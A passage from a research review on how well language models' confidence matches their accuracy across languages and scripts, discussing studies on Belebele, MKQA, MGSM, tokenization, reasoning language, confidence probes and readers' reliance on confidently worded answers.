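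With 400 questions per language, many of these differences could be noise. On MMMLU, with 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for ECE in English was 3.9% to 8.8% for LLaMA3 and 17.2% to 24.6% for Aya. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so intervals for 400 questions should be about 1.6 times as wide, or 8 to 12 points. Two languages would have to differ by roughly 5 to 8 points for the difference to mean much. Hebrew differs from Arabic by 5.4 points, which is within that range, and from Persian by 8.7 points, which is just above it. Only Chinese clearly differs from every other language in the table. The margin of error for AUROC at this accuracy is about 5 points either way, so most values in the last column can't be distinguished from one another.

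Small samples also raise ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 400 answers spread evenly over eight bins, the accuracy in each bin of 50 would differ from the mean confidence by about 5 points on average by chance, so its ECE would be about 5%. LLaMA3's ECE of 4.0% in English is therefore about as low as this test can measure.

If the Hebrew result is real, the problem lies in LLaMA3's level of confidence, since its AUROC in Hebrew is within a point of its AUROC in Norwegian. Assigning every answer the same confidence $a$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy, would give a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. In Hebrew that is 17.6%, slightly better than LLaMA3's actual score of 17.8%. In Norwegian it is 16.5%, worse than LLaMA3's 14.7%.

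Zhou and colleagues don't report mean confidence for each Belebele language, so LLaMA3 could be overconfident or underconfident in Hebrew. Underconfidence seems more likely, because on the subset of Belebele used to test repairs, the model's mean confidence was 58.3% and its accuracy was 68.6%. In Chinese, overconfidence can contribute no more to ECE than the share of wrong answers, which was 23.5%, so at least 7 of the 30.6 points of ECE must come from underconfidence. LLaMA3's low confidence in Chinese on MMMLU probably reflected uncertainty about how to write the answer, and the same uncertainty may explain its underconfidence in Chinese on Belebele, and perhaps in Hebrew and Korean too.

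The weighting problem that casts doubt on the MMMLU figures is less of a concern for Belebele, where every ECE is within the limit set by the Brier score. The highest ECEs, all above 60%, are for Armenian, Burmese, Georgian and Khmer, each of which has its own left-to-right script. But LLaMA3 got at most 4% of the questions right in these languages, so it was presumably not answering with an option letter.

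### More matched pairs

Reading direction also seems to be a poor guide to calibration in languages where LLaMA3 is less accurate. Urdu and Mesopotamian Arabic, the spoken Arabic of Iraq, are both written right to left in the Arabic script, and LLaMA3's accuracy is similar in the two (59.5% and 58.2%). Yet Urdu has an ECE of 19.7% and an AUROC of 67.3%, while Mesopotamian Arabic has an ECE of 7.1% and an AUROC of 78.4%. Telugu, a left-to-right language of southern India with the same accuracy as Urdu, has an ECE of 7.2% and an AUROC of 73.7%. On both measures, the two right-to-left languages differ more from each other than either does from Telugu, which also uses a different script.

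Arabic and Russian are also a useful pair because tokenizers split them about equally. LLaMA3's accuracy is 79.5% in Arabic and 81.2% in Russian, and its ECE is 11.8% and 10.4%, a difference well within the noise. AUROC is 74.2% in Arabic and 81.0% in Russian, a gap that is about the smallest 400 questions can detect. Even if that gap is real, it would be weak evidence for an effect of reading direction, because models have more Russian text to learn from.

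To look for an effect of tokenization, the best candidate is the heavily split Amharic. LLaMA3 answered 34.8% of the Amharic questions correctly. It had exactly the same accuracy in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda that uses Latin letters. The other measures are almost identical:

| Language | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 34.8 | 5.0 | 63.2 | 21.5 |
| Kinyarwanda | 34.8 | 4.7 | 63.3 | 21.3 |

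So the Ge'ez script and its heavy splitting into tokens had no visible effect on calibration beyond their effect, if any, on accuracy. But LLaMA3 is mostly guessing in both languages, which keeps ECE low and leaves little room for a difference to appear. For the same reason, the ECE of 5.0% is not evidence that LLaMA3's confidence is more useful in Amharic than in Hebrew. Matching by accuracy also can't detect harm that tokenization does to accuracy itself, because the matching removes it.

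### One language, two scripts

Six languages appear twice in the results, apparently once in their usual script and once in Latin letters. Zhou and colleagues label each row with a language code that omits the script, so the scripts assigned below are inferred from accuracy and row order. One row of each pair has much higher accuracy, which suggests the usual script. The row order matches the result of sorting the full codes alphabetically and taking every ninth one. Full codes put the script after the language, so Arabic in Arabic script ("Arab") should come before Arabic in Latin script ("Latn"), but Sinhala in Latin script should come before Sinhala in its own script ("Sinh"). Accuracy and row order agree for all six languages.

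In each cell, the figure for the usual script comes before the slash and the figure for Latin letters after it:

| Language | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 79.5 / 29.8 | 11.8 / 3.6 | 74.2 / 56.4 |
| Urdu | 59.5 / 41.2 | 19.7 / 4.3 | 67.3 / 64.8 |
| Hindi | 67.0 / 57.0 | 14.0 / 4.7 | 72.9 / 72.1 |
| Bengali | 65.5 / 35.2 | 10.1 / 4.9 | 72.6 / 59.9 |
| Sinhala | 58.8 / 32.2 | 10.3 / 3.8 | 72.7 / 59.2 |
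| Nepali | 59.8 / 32.5 | 5.1 / 6.3 | 74.8 / 59.9 |

ECE is lower in Latin letters in every language but Nepali. Romanizing Arabic lowers LLaMA3's ECE but makes the model nearly useless. Accuracy falls by 50 points to just above chance, and confidence falls to a similar level, so the gap between the two is small. AUROC drops to 56.4%, and the Brier score is 20.8%, almost the same as the 20.9% that a constant confidence of 29.8% would give. The Brier scores for Bengali, Sinhala and Nepali in Latin letters are also within about half a point of what a constant confidence would give in each language.

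In Hindi, by contrast, the improvement may be genuine. LLaMA3 loses 10 points of accuracy in Latin letters, but its AUROC hardly changes and its ECE falls from 14.0% to 4.7%. Urdu shows a similar pattern with a larger loss of accuracy. This is possibly because, after a passage in Latin letters, the model puts more of its probability on the letters A, B, C and D and less on other tokens. That would fit the signs of underconfidence in other scripts, but nobody has tested it.

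The Arabic result is the clearest evidence here against reading direction as the main cause. LLaMA3 does far worse on romanized Arabic than on Arabic script, even though romanized Arabic runs left to right in the script most common in training data. This is probably because people write little long-form Arabic in Latin letters and spell it inconsistently when they do, so changing the script also makes the text much less like the training data.

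Hindi and Urdu allow a more careful test. They are close to a single language in everyday speech, but Hindi is written left to right in Devanagari and Urdu right to left in the Arabic script. In these scripts, LLaMA3 is 7.5 points more accurate in Hindi and its AUROC is 5.6 points higher. If script or direction caused these gaps, they should shrink when both languages are written in Latin letters, but the accuracy gap grows to 15.8 points and the AUROC gap to 7.3. The increases could be noise, but neither gap shrinks. Formal Hindi and Urdu also differ in vocabulary, and the romanized versions may follow different spelling conventions, so the tests differ in more than script. Still, Urdu's script doesn't seem to be the reason LLaMA3 does worse in Urdu than in Hindi.

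Work on the inner layers of models also suggests that they don't store knowledge separately for each script. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) studied how Gemma 2, Llama 2 and Mistral models handle Hindi, Tamil, Georgian and several other languages. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate layers to show which tokens it would produce if it stopped early. Pieces of the romanized word often appeared in these layers before the word appeared in its own script. When the researchers took the internal activations for a word in one prompt and inserted them into a prompt about another word, the model tended to translate the inserted word. This worked similarly whether the inserted word had been written in its own script or in Latin letters.

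The difference between the tasks may explain why romanization lowers LLaMA3's Arabic score by 50 points even if concepts are shared between scripts in this way. Saji and colleagues used common single words with several worked examples, while Belebele requires a model to read a whole passage. A model could recognise "door" in romanized Hindi and still fail to follow a paragraph. Saji and colleagues' study also doesn't measure calibration.

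### Invented languages in five scripts

Real languages differ in how much of their text a model was trained on. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) avoided this by using invented languages. A program generates two vocabularies of made-up words and a set of paired rules that produce matching sentences in both languages. The model receives the rules and a sentence in one language, and must translate it into the other. Because each sentence has a known translation, the researchers could require an exact match.

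One experiment kept the source language in Latin letters and changed the script of the target language. No model had seen any of the words before, so this test comes closer to isolating script than a test on any natural language would. It doesn't fully remove the effect of data, because models have seen more Latin letters than Hebrew ones and have better tokens for the Latin ones.

The figures are the percentage of translations that were exact. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and its smaller version, they are averages over seven grammars with 46 to 8,026 rules. Google's Gemma 3 scored zero on larger grammars, so its averages cover only the three smallest.

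| Target script | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 69.4 | 52.7 | 24.4 |
| Latin with diacritics | 69.3 | 53.3 | 23.9 |
| Cyrillic | 63.1 | 51.7 | 26.2 |
| Hebrew | 64.0 | 42.4 | 33.6 |
| Hebrew with vowel points | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Petty and colleagues conclude that models do best in Latin script, worse in Cyrillic and worse still in Hebrew. Their detailed results support that order only for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 did about equally well in Cyrillic and Hebrew, and Gemma 3 did better in Hebrew than in Latin. GPT-5's gaps between scripts are also small compared with its differences between individual grammars. In Cyrillic, for example, it scored 98.3% on a grammar with 46 rules, 81.2% on one with 66 and 94.6% on one with 106. The increase in rules can't explain this pattern, because the score fell and then rose.

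The effect on GPT-5 mini was largest with 826 rules, where it got 80.0% right in Latin letters, 76.2% in Cyrillic and 40.8% in Hebrew. A smaller model may be less reliable at producing unfamiliar sequences of letters, even when the right word is in its instructions. Some of the errors fit this explanation. In one Cyrillic translation, a model put a letter from the Indian script Devanagari inside a word.

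Difficulty alone doesn't explain the zero for Hebrew with vowel points. With the smallest grammar, GPT-5 scored 99.6% without the points and 0% with them, and no model got any pointed sentence right at any length. Petty and colleagues suggest that models tend to produce sequences of tokens that resemble their training text, in which pointed Hebrew is rare. A model that left out the points, for instance, would fail every time. An encoding mismatch could also produce the zero. Unicode allows some marks on the same letter to be stored in different orders that look identical on screen, so an exact comparison could reject a correct word unless the scoring program first put the marks in a standard order. In either case, the zero wouldn't show that models can't follow grammatical rules in Hebrew.

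The experiment didn't record confidence, but its accuracy results indicate how much miscalibration script could cause on a task like this. If a model's confidence stayed the same when the target changed from Latin to Hebrew, its overconfidence would rise by as much as its accuracy fell, about 5 points for GPT-5 and 10 for GPT-5 mini. If its confidence also fell, the increase would be smaller.

### Tokens per word and accuracy

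Another approach is to test whether accuracy falls as the number of tokens per word rises. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models multiple-choice questions on five school and professional subjects in 16 African languages. For each subject and each of the ten models with available tokenizers, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against tokens per word.

All 50 regression lines slope downward, but tokens per word account for anywhere from zero to 52% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2$), and for less than 10% in 14 cases. Only 24 of the slopes are statistically significant on their own, and 12 remain so after correction for multiple tests. The steepest slope is for Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics, where accuracy was 18.5 points lower for each additional token per word. For DeepSeek R1 on questions about global facts, it was 0.2 points lower.

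The best fit, with an $R^2$ of 52%, is for the model Aya 23 in elementary mathematics. Its average accuracy in the African languages was 25.8%, about what random guessing would achieve, so this fit is weak evidence of how tokenization affects a model that can do the task. The published statistics also imply 17 data points for each line, one more than the number of languages. If the extra point is English, which has few tokens per word and high accuracy, it could account for part of the slope in many cases.

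Amharic is the most interesting language here because of its script. Lundin and colleagues place it in the middle of their range for tokens per word and give Swahili's 2.8 as an example of a high value. That is hard to reconcile with Edman and colleagues and Somide, who count about eight or nine tokens per word for Amharic. A straight line relating accuracy to tokens per word also couldn't extend that far, since GPT-4o's line for microeconomics would predict an accuracy below zero at nine tokens per word.

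Even a good fit wouldn't show that splitting causes the errors, because languages with more tokens per word also tend to have less training text. Lundin and colleagues say they can't separate the two, but their results suggest that the effect of splitting isn't fixed. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as V3, with essentially the same tokenizer. In microeconomics, each additional token per word was associated with accuracy 15.7 points lower in V3 but only 8.8 points lower in R1. The average gap between English and the African languages was also smaller in R1, at 23 points compared with 34 in V3. Further training and longer reasoning reduced the gap without changing how words are split.

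These regressions show that accuracy tends to be lower where words take more tokens. Calibration also depends on whether confidence falls with accuracy, which the study does not show because the models answered only with a letter.

### Changing the tokenizer

The most direct evidence on tokenization and confidence comes from Korean. *How Does a Language-Specific Tokenizer Affect LLMs?* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that had seen barely any Korean. One version kept the original tokenizer, and the other had many Korean tokens added to its vocabulary. Both were then trained on the same text, nine parts Korean to one part English. The new tokens reduced the average length of a test sentence from 325 tokens to 126, and the share of tokens that were single bytes from 49% to 1%.

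The researchers tested both models on sentences with one possible continuation, which three annotators had checked. The missing piece was either a unit that is a single token for both models, a character that is a single token only in the extended vocabulary, or a word that takes several tokens in both. In an easy version, the model saw the complete sentence first, while the hard version gave only the beginning.

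Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the original tokenizer produced more accurate predictions than the extended one, though the two were almost equal on whole words in the hard version. With the extended tokenizer, the model was less confident when it was wrong about a character or a word, but more confident when it was wrong about a unit that was a single token in both tokenizers. Seo and colleagues emphasise the first of these confidence results and conclude that a language-specific tokenizer makes a model less confident when it is wrong.

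Part of this has a simpler explanation. In UTF-8, a Korean character takes three bytes. Once a model has generated the first, the encoding rules out most continuations, so the remaining bytes can have high probabilities even if the character is wrong. The original tokenizer often has to produce a character byte by byte, whereas the extended one produces it in a single step, without easily predicted bytes to raise its average. For the same reason, token probabilities are hard to compare between English and Amharic. The two models take the same number of steps only on single tokens, and there the extended tokenizer had the opposite effect.

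The confidence measure adds to the difficulty. Seo and colleagues divide the highest probability at each step by the average of the highest probabilities at earlier steps, to correct for the difference in vocabulary size. This ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability and can't be used to calculate ECE. It also depends on the text before the missing piece, which the original tokenizer splits into many more tokens, including many predictable bytes.

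The experiment shows that changing a model's vocabulary can change its confidence even when the language, script, reading direction and training text stay the same. Comparisons between languages cannot show this. It is still unclear whether the change improves calibration, and the results may not apply to larger models, because this model is small and had little time to learn its newly added tokens.

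### Page images and reading order

Reading direction matters more when a model receives an image of a page, because it has to work out where each line begins and which column comes first. Readers of a two-column Arabic page start with the right-hand column, so a model that starts with the left-hand one could recognise every letter correctly and still produce text in the wrong order. Arabic tables also usually have their first column on the right.

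*MDPBench*, a test of how well systems convert page images into text, includes Arabic but not Hebrew. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MDPBench*, collected 850 digital pages in 17 languages and photographed each one three times, on paper or on a screen, with bent pages, poor light and odd angles. A page's score averages the results for its text, tables and formulas. Here are six of the systems, on a scale from 0 to 100, with two left-to-right scripts beside Arabic:

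| System | Average for Latin scripts | Arabic | Hindi | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.4 | 89.4 | 90.4 | 80.6 |
| dots.mocr | 81.7 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 77.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 67.8 | 71.7 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 63.4 | 63.8 |
| GLM-OCR | 78.7 | 21.7 | 39.6 | 27.4 |
| MinerU-2.5-VLM | 63.0 | 1.3 | 9.0 | 11.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro and dots.mocr, a specialised open model, both score slightly higher on Arabic than on the average Latin-script language, while MinerU-2.5-VLM fails almost completely on Arabic. The systems that fail in Arabic also do very badly in Hindi and Thai, and MinerU-2.5-VLM scores only 8.6 in Russian. The simplest explanation is that their developers trained them little or not at all on these scripts. Each page's score combines several kinds of content, so it can't show how much of the remaining loss in Arabic comes from reading the page in the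 wrong order.

Such errors could make confidence less reliable in systems where one model transcribes a page and another answers questions using only the transcript. If the transcript puts the columns in the wrong order, the second model may give a confident answer that is correct for the transcript but wrong for the page. A calibration test that uses clean text files would not detect this problem.

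## Confidence in written answers

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no list of options, so the model writes its answer as a sequence of tokens. This avoids one problem with the multiple-choice results, where some of a model's apparent uncertainty was about how to write an option letter. But the confidence score now depends on how many tokens the answer takes, and someone has to judge whether a freely worded answer is right. Token counts and grading can both differ between languages even if the model's factual knowledge is the same in each.

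### What the number of tokens does to the score

Splitting an answer into more tokens can lower the product of its token probabilities. At 0.9 per token, an answer of two English tokens scores 0.81, and the same answer in five Hebrew tokens scores 0.59. The geometric mean is 0.9 for both, but it can overstate confidence when a tokenizer splits a letter into bytes and the later bytes are easy to predict. If the three bytes of an Amharic letter have probabilities of 0.4, 0.95 and 0.99, the joint probability of the letter is 0.38, but the geometric mean is 0.72. Multiplying the byte probabilities within each letter before averaging over letters would remove this distortion.

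These numbers are illustrative, and how often real text produces such cases depends on the tokenizer. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that single bytes of this kind make up 0.003% to 45% of all tokens, depending on the script, and that the MiniMax and MiniCPM5 tokenizers split every Lao and Burmese character into bytes. The later bytes aren't always easy to predict either. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports that models that write in bytes sometimes produce sequences that don't form a valid character, and that this happens more often with rare characters.

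Researchers have mostly studied the effect of answer length without comparing languages. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) explains that multiplying token probabilities makes longer answers appear more uncertain, and *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) adds that averaging per token removes only part of this bias. In *TokUR* (2025), averaging lowered the AUROC of token probabilities on three sets of maths problems, and length alone was a competitive signal of whether a solution was wrong. This makes sense within one language, where a long solution may mean that the model had difficulty, but an answer in another language may be longer only because the tokenizer splits its words into more tokens.

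No published study seems to have measured how much token counts alone distort confidence in Hebrew, Arabic or Amharic. The closest is the Korean experiment by Seo and colleagues, which changed the tokenizer and kept the language the same, but its normalized score wasn't a probability.

### Early results with GPT-3.5

Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023), in *Confidently Wrong*, put 1,000 trivia questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in six languages. For each language, a native speaker checked the machine translations and then judged whether every answer was right and whether its wording was confident. The results, in percent:

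| Language | Confident wording | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.0 | 83.1 |
| German | 99.0 | 77.7 |
| Dutch | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| Spanish | 97.9 | 70.0 |
| Hindi | 100.0 | 13.0 |
| Amharic | 27.8 | 0.5 |

The model almost never expressed doubt in any language, so its overconfidence in each language depended almost entirely on its accuracy in that language. Amharic looks like an exception only because 72% of the model's Amharic answers were unintelligible, so the annotator couldn't rate their confidence.

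Token probabilities contained some information that the wording lacked. They correlated with correctness in English (0.23) and in every other language except Hindi, though the Amharic correlation is based on fewer than ten correct answers.

GPT-3.5 answered 19% of the Hindi questions in English, and 44% of those answers were right. They made up about two thirds of its correct answers to Hindi questions. When it answered in Hindi, it was right about 5% of the time. The comparison doesn't prove that writing in English helped, because the model may have switched to English mainly for questions about English names, which could be easier.

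The study also shows that automatic marking can distort comparisons between languages. When a program searched the text for accepted answers, measured accuracy was 2.6 points lower in English and 9 points lower in German than when people judged the answers. Relying on the program would therefore have overstated the model's overconfidence in German, relative to English, by about 6 points. The same could easily happen in Hebrew and Arabic scripts, where names can have several spellings.

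Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, covered five languages and compared three measures of confidence: length-corrected probability, *P(True)* and stated confidence. They used four sets of questions about trivia, school arithmetic, common sense and science. These are the averages over all measures and question sets, in percent:

| Model and metric | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
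|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 68.7 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 67.9 |
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 23.0 | 29.8 | 29.7 | 30.8 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC | 67.3 | 63.7 | 65.1 | 68.0 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ECE | 22.8 | 22.6 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 34.8 |

ECE was mostly higher outside English, but AUROC was about the same, with Japanese slightly ahead of English in both models. This is nearly the reverse of the multiple-choice results, where the AUROC gap was more consistent than the ECE gap. Lucky guesses may explain part of the difference, since they lower AUROC where a model guesses more often and are rare when it has to write the answer. GPT-3.5's results fit this explanation, because its only clear English advantage in AUROC (65% against 59%) was on the common-sense questions, which are multiple-choice. Llama 3.1's results don't fit, because its English advantage was larger on trivia than on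 common sense.

Xue and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the questions and removed those whose versions didn't agree in meaning. This excluded 762 of 2,000 trivia questions and 360 of 1,000 science questions. The remaining questions are presumably easier to translate, so the study may understate the gap.

### Open questions and arithmetic

After their multiple-choice tests, Zhou and colleagues tested the same 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model on written answers. They took 500 questions per language from MKQA, a set of short factual questions, and 250 from MGSM, a set of school arithmetic problems that the model works through step by step. MKQA covers 26 languages, including Arabic and Hebrew, but neither is in the seven-language MKQA sample or the MGSM sample.

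They measured confidence in four ways. Two of them average over the tokens of the answer: the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the margin, which is the gap between the most probable token and the runner-up. The third is *P(True)*, and the fourth is confidence stated on a scale from 1 to 9. The results for MKQA, in percent, with ECE in the last four columns:

| Language | Accuracy | *P(True)* | Stated | Geometric mean | Margin |
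|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 13.5 | 10.6 |
| French | 43.2 | 24.2 | 32.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 |
| German | 43.0 | 26.3 | 31.2 | 23.4 | 23.7 |
| Spanish | 42.8 | 25.7 | 31.0 | 25.2 | 24.1 |
| Russian | 26.4 | 37.4 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 41.2 |
| Thai | 24.0 | 34.1 | 47.2 | 44.5 | 47.6 |
| Japanese | 18.4 | 42.4 | 55.7 | 45.3 | 47.7 |

And for MGSM:

| Language | Accuracy | *P(True)* | Stated | Geometric mean | Margin |
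|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.6 | 11.0 | 12.8 | 18.9 | 15.9 |
| Spanish | 56.4 | 13.0 | 16.3 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| German | 51.6 | 10.9 | 21.7 | 32.5 | 30.3 |
| Russian | 47.2 | 13.5 | 19.2 | 37.9 | 36.4 |
| French | 44.8 | 9.5 | 24.4 | 40.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 44.0 | 17.1 | 25.6 | 40.0 | 37.9 |
| Thai | 36.4 | 12.2 | 28.8 | 48.4 | 47.6 |
| Bengali | 14.0 | 12.2 | 30.4 | 73.3 | 70.7 |

English has the lowest ECE in every column except *P(True)* on MGSM. Adding accuracy and ECE from the two tables also gives an estimate of LLaMA3's mean confidence, assuming the model is overconfident at every confidence level, since ECE then equals mean confidence minus accuracy. For the geometric mean on MGSM, the sum is between 84% and 88% in all eight languages, although accuracy ranges from 14% to 66%. On MKQA, it is between 63% and 69% in all seven languages. The sums would be unlikely to be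 so similar if the assumption were badly wrong.

LLaMA3 assigned about the same probability to the tokens it wrote in every language, however often its answers were wrong. Nearly all of the ECE gap between languages on this measure therefore comes from differences in accuracy. This isn't surprising for arithmetic, because most tokens in a worked solution are routine words and copied numbers, whose probabilities are weak evidence of whether the final answer is correct.

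This fits the scarce-data explanation and doesn't suggest that tokenization has a large effect. If splitting letters into predictable bytes strongly inflated the geometric mean, LLaMA3 should look much more confident in Bengali than in English, but its estimated confidence is 87% in Bengali and 85% in English. A real fall in confidence could still have offset an inflation of about the same size.

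Stated confidence did better on MGSM, where it fell from English to Bengali, though by less than accuracy. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at least 53% in English and at most 44% in Bengali.

### When the model judges its own answer

*P(True)* is the exception on MGSM, with an ECE between 9.5% and 17.1% in every language. Zhou and colleagues asked in English whether the proposed answer was correct, whatever the language of the problem. They suggest that the English wording dominated the result, so the measure bypassed anything that depends on the original language.

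That explanation doesn't fit the numbers well. If the English wording had fixed the confidence at a similar level everywhere, ECE would have risen as accuracy fell, as it did for the geometric mean. By the same bound as before, *P(True)* must have averaged at least 54% in English and at most 27% in Bengali, so it fell along with accuracy. Xue and colleagues used multilingual prompts and also found a fairly even ECE for *P(True)* on arithmetic with Llama 3.1, from 8% in French to 17% in Chinese, so English wording doesn't seem necessary.

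But an even ECE doesn't establish that the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The model might answer "true" less often about Bengali text in general, which would match its low accuracy there. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) reports an extreme case with Qwen3 8B. On MKQA in Spanish, *P(True)* had an ECE of 19%, better than stated confidence at 59%, but an AUROC of 30%, worse than chance. The model's accuracy was 18%, so it would have had about the same ECE if it had given every answer a confidence near zero. In Xue and colleagues' arithmetic test, the AUROC of *P(True)* for Llama 3.1 was between 57% and 71%, which is some evidence of discrimination, though not much.

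The exception also disappears on factual questions. On MKQA, *P(True)* had an ECE of 19.2% in English and an average of 31.7% in the other languages. Checking a sum may be easier than checking a fact because the model can redo a calculation, even if it misread the question the first time, but can't recall a fact it never learned.

### Reasoning in English about another language

A model may be less reliable in a language with little training text because it has trouble understanding the question or trouble writing the answer. Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, separated these two causes by changing the language the model reasons in while keeping the question the same. They tested nine methods of estimating uncertainty in 22 languages, from those with plenty of training text to those with little, on models of several sizes and designs.

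The questions came from two human-curated multiple-choice sets, but the models had to write out long reasoning before choosing an option. The reasoning gives the uncertainty methods a long text to work on, and the chosen option is simple to mark. Marking the option avoids using a second model as judge or scores based on similarity of meaning, either of which could work less well in some languages.

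The language the models reasoned in affected their uncertainty estimates more than the language of the question did. When the models reasoned in English about questions in low-resource languages, the estimates improved substantially, and the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages closed. Alfarano and colleagues conclude that the models mostly understand low-resource languages but have trouble writing in them.

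The result suggests that much of the calibration problem arises after the model has read the text. If unfamiliar letters and the splitting of words into many tokens mainly prevented models from understanding questions, reasoning in English couldn't close the gap.

The improvement from switching to English reasoning has several possible causes. One is data scarcity, since a model has seen more reasoning in English than in, say, Swahili. Another is tokenization, since English text avoids the heavy splitting that harms measures based on token probabilities. Stated confidence doesn't depend on token probabilities in the same way, so if it improved as much as the other methods, that would count against tokenization as the main reason. English reasoning may also raise accuracy, and on a multiple-choice test, fewer guesses would by themselves make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

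The method probably has two limits. It might help much less with questions about letters, because a model can translate the meaning of a Hebrew question into English and continue from there, but it can't translate the spelling of a Hebrew word. English is also not always the best language for factual questions. Xue and colleagues asked a separate set of 857 questions about Britain and America, France, China, Japan and Thailand, each in all five languages. Both accuracy and confidence estimates were best when the language matched the place.

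Token probabilities gave the best estimates in smaller models, while stated confidence did in larger ones. Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern. Stated confidence had a higher average AUROC than length-corrected probability in GPT-3.5 (70% against 65%) but a much lower one in the small Llama 3.1 (63% against 74%). They attribute the difference to GPT-3.5 being better at following instructions. The poor results for stated confidence in 8-billion-parameter models, including Zhou and colleagues' MKQA results, may therefore not apply to the much larger models that most people now use.

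Long reasoning can improve a model's stated confidence even when the language stays the same. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma studied a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then gave its confidence. Forcing it to reason at length before its final answer made its stated confidence much more useful, even for simple factual questions. But reasoning alone doesn't close the gap between languages, since LLaMA3 still showed that gap on the MGSM problems when it worked through them step by step.

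### Confidence probes trained in one language

Another approach estimates confidence from the model's internal activations instead of from what it writes about its confidence. Kyriakou and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted average of the activations in all layers and turns it into a probability that the answer is right. They trained it on answers in French and applied it to five other languages without further training. For comparison, they also trained a separate probe in each of those languages.

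The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, in percent, with the probe reading the activations at the last token of the answer:

| Language | Model's accuracy | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, own-language probe | ECE, French probe | ECE, own-language probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18 | 82 | 82 | 12 | 12 |
| Spanish | 18 | 82 | 83 | 20 | 11 |
| Russian | 13 | 80 | 79 | 16 | 11 |
| Polish | 16 | 73 | 82 | 24 | 11 |
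| English | 26 | 70 | 78 | 22 | 13 |
| Japanese | 12 | 64 | 87 | 16 | 7 |

The French probe worked almost perfectly in Spanish and poorly in Japanese. Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that discrimination declines roughly with linguistic distance. Script doesn't explain these results, because the probe did better in Russian, which uses Cyrillic, than in Polish or English. On their other test, made from 4,215 multiple-choice questions that still make sense without the answer options, the probe's AUROC was between 72% and 75% in all five languages, including Japanese.

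Qwen3 got only 12% of the questions right in Japanese, but a probe trained on Japanese had an AUROC of 87%, the highest in the table. The activations therefore contained a good signal about which answers were right, but the French probe didn't detect it. However, the version of GPT-4.1 that marked the answers agreed less with human annotators in Japanese than in the other languages. Its errors were mostly correct answers marked as wrong.

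Calibration carried over less predictably. Kyriakou and colleagues link it to how much the model's accuracy differs between the two languages, since a probe trained on a language where 27% of answers are right predicts roughly that share in others. That explanation is sensible but incomplete, because on the second test the French probe's ECE was 42% in Russian and 31% in Japanese, although Qwen3's accuracy was 22% in both.

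Other work also finds the internal signal in languages where the answers are poor, but differs on how well it transfers between languages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* tested three detectors, programs that flag probably false answers, on four models and five tasks. In low-resource languages, the detectors' accuracy often fell several times less than the models' accuracy. But the detectors did not stay accurate in a new language unless they were trained on examples from it.

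*Truth from uncertainty*, from MBZUAI, the AI university in Abu Dhabi, reports more encouraging results. Detectors trained only on English outperformed other systems by 13% in German, 10% in Chinese and 9% in Russian. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a transferred detector can beat the available alternatives and still fall well short of one trained in the language, as the French probe did in Polish.

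None of Kyriakou and colleagues' six languages is written from right to left. For Hebrew or Arabic, it is safest to expect that a probe could find a useful signal, but that training it would require some labeled answers in that language.

### How readers interpret stated certainty

A model can also express confidence in words such as "I think" or "definitely", and their effect depends on the reader. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied both the models' wording and its effect on readers. They first had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions per language and include an expression of certainty in each answer. Crowdworkers who reported advanced proficiency in the language rated GPT-4o's expressions as weak, moderate or strong, and the researchers trained classifiers on those ratings to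 label the Llama answers.

The models largely followed the habits of each language. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence were weak, while 42% were strong in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. GPT-4o was about as accurate in Japanese as in German, so how often it writes "I think" reflects convention at least as much as knowledge.

The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages: French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with only the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's...". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. Because the same people were tested in both languages, a difference between the languages is less likely to come from who took part.

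| Percent | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers relied on strong wording | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Product of the two | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 11.7 |

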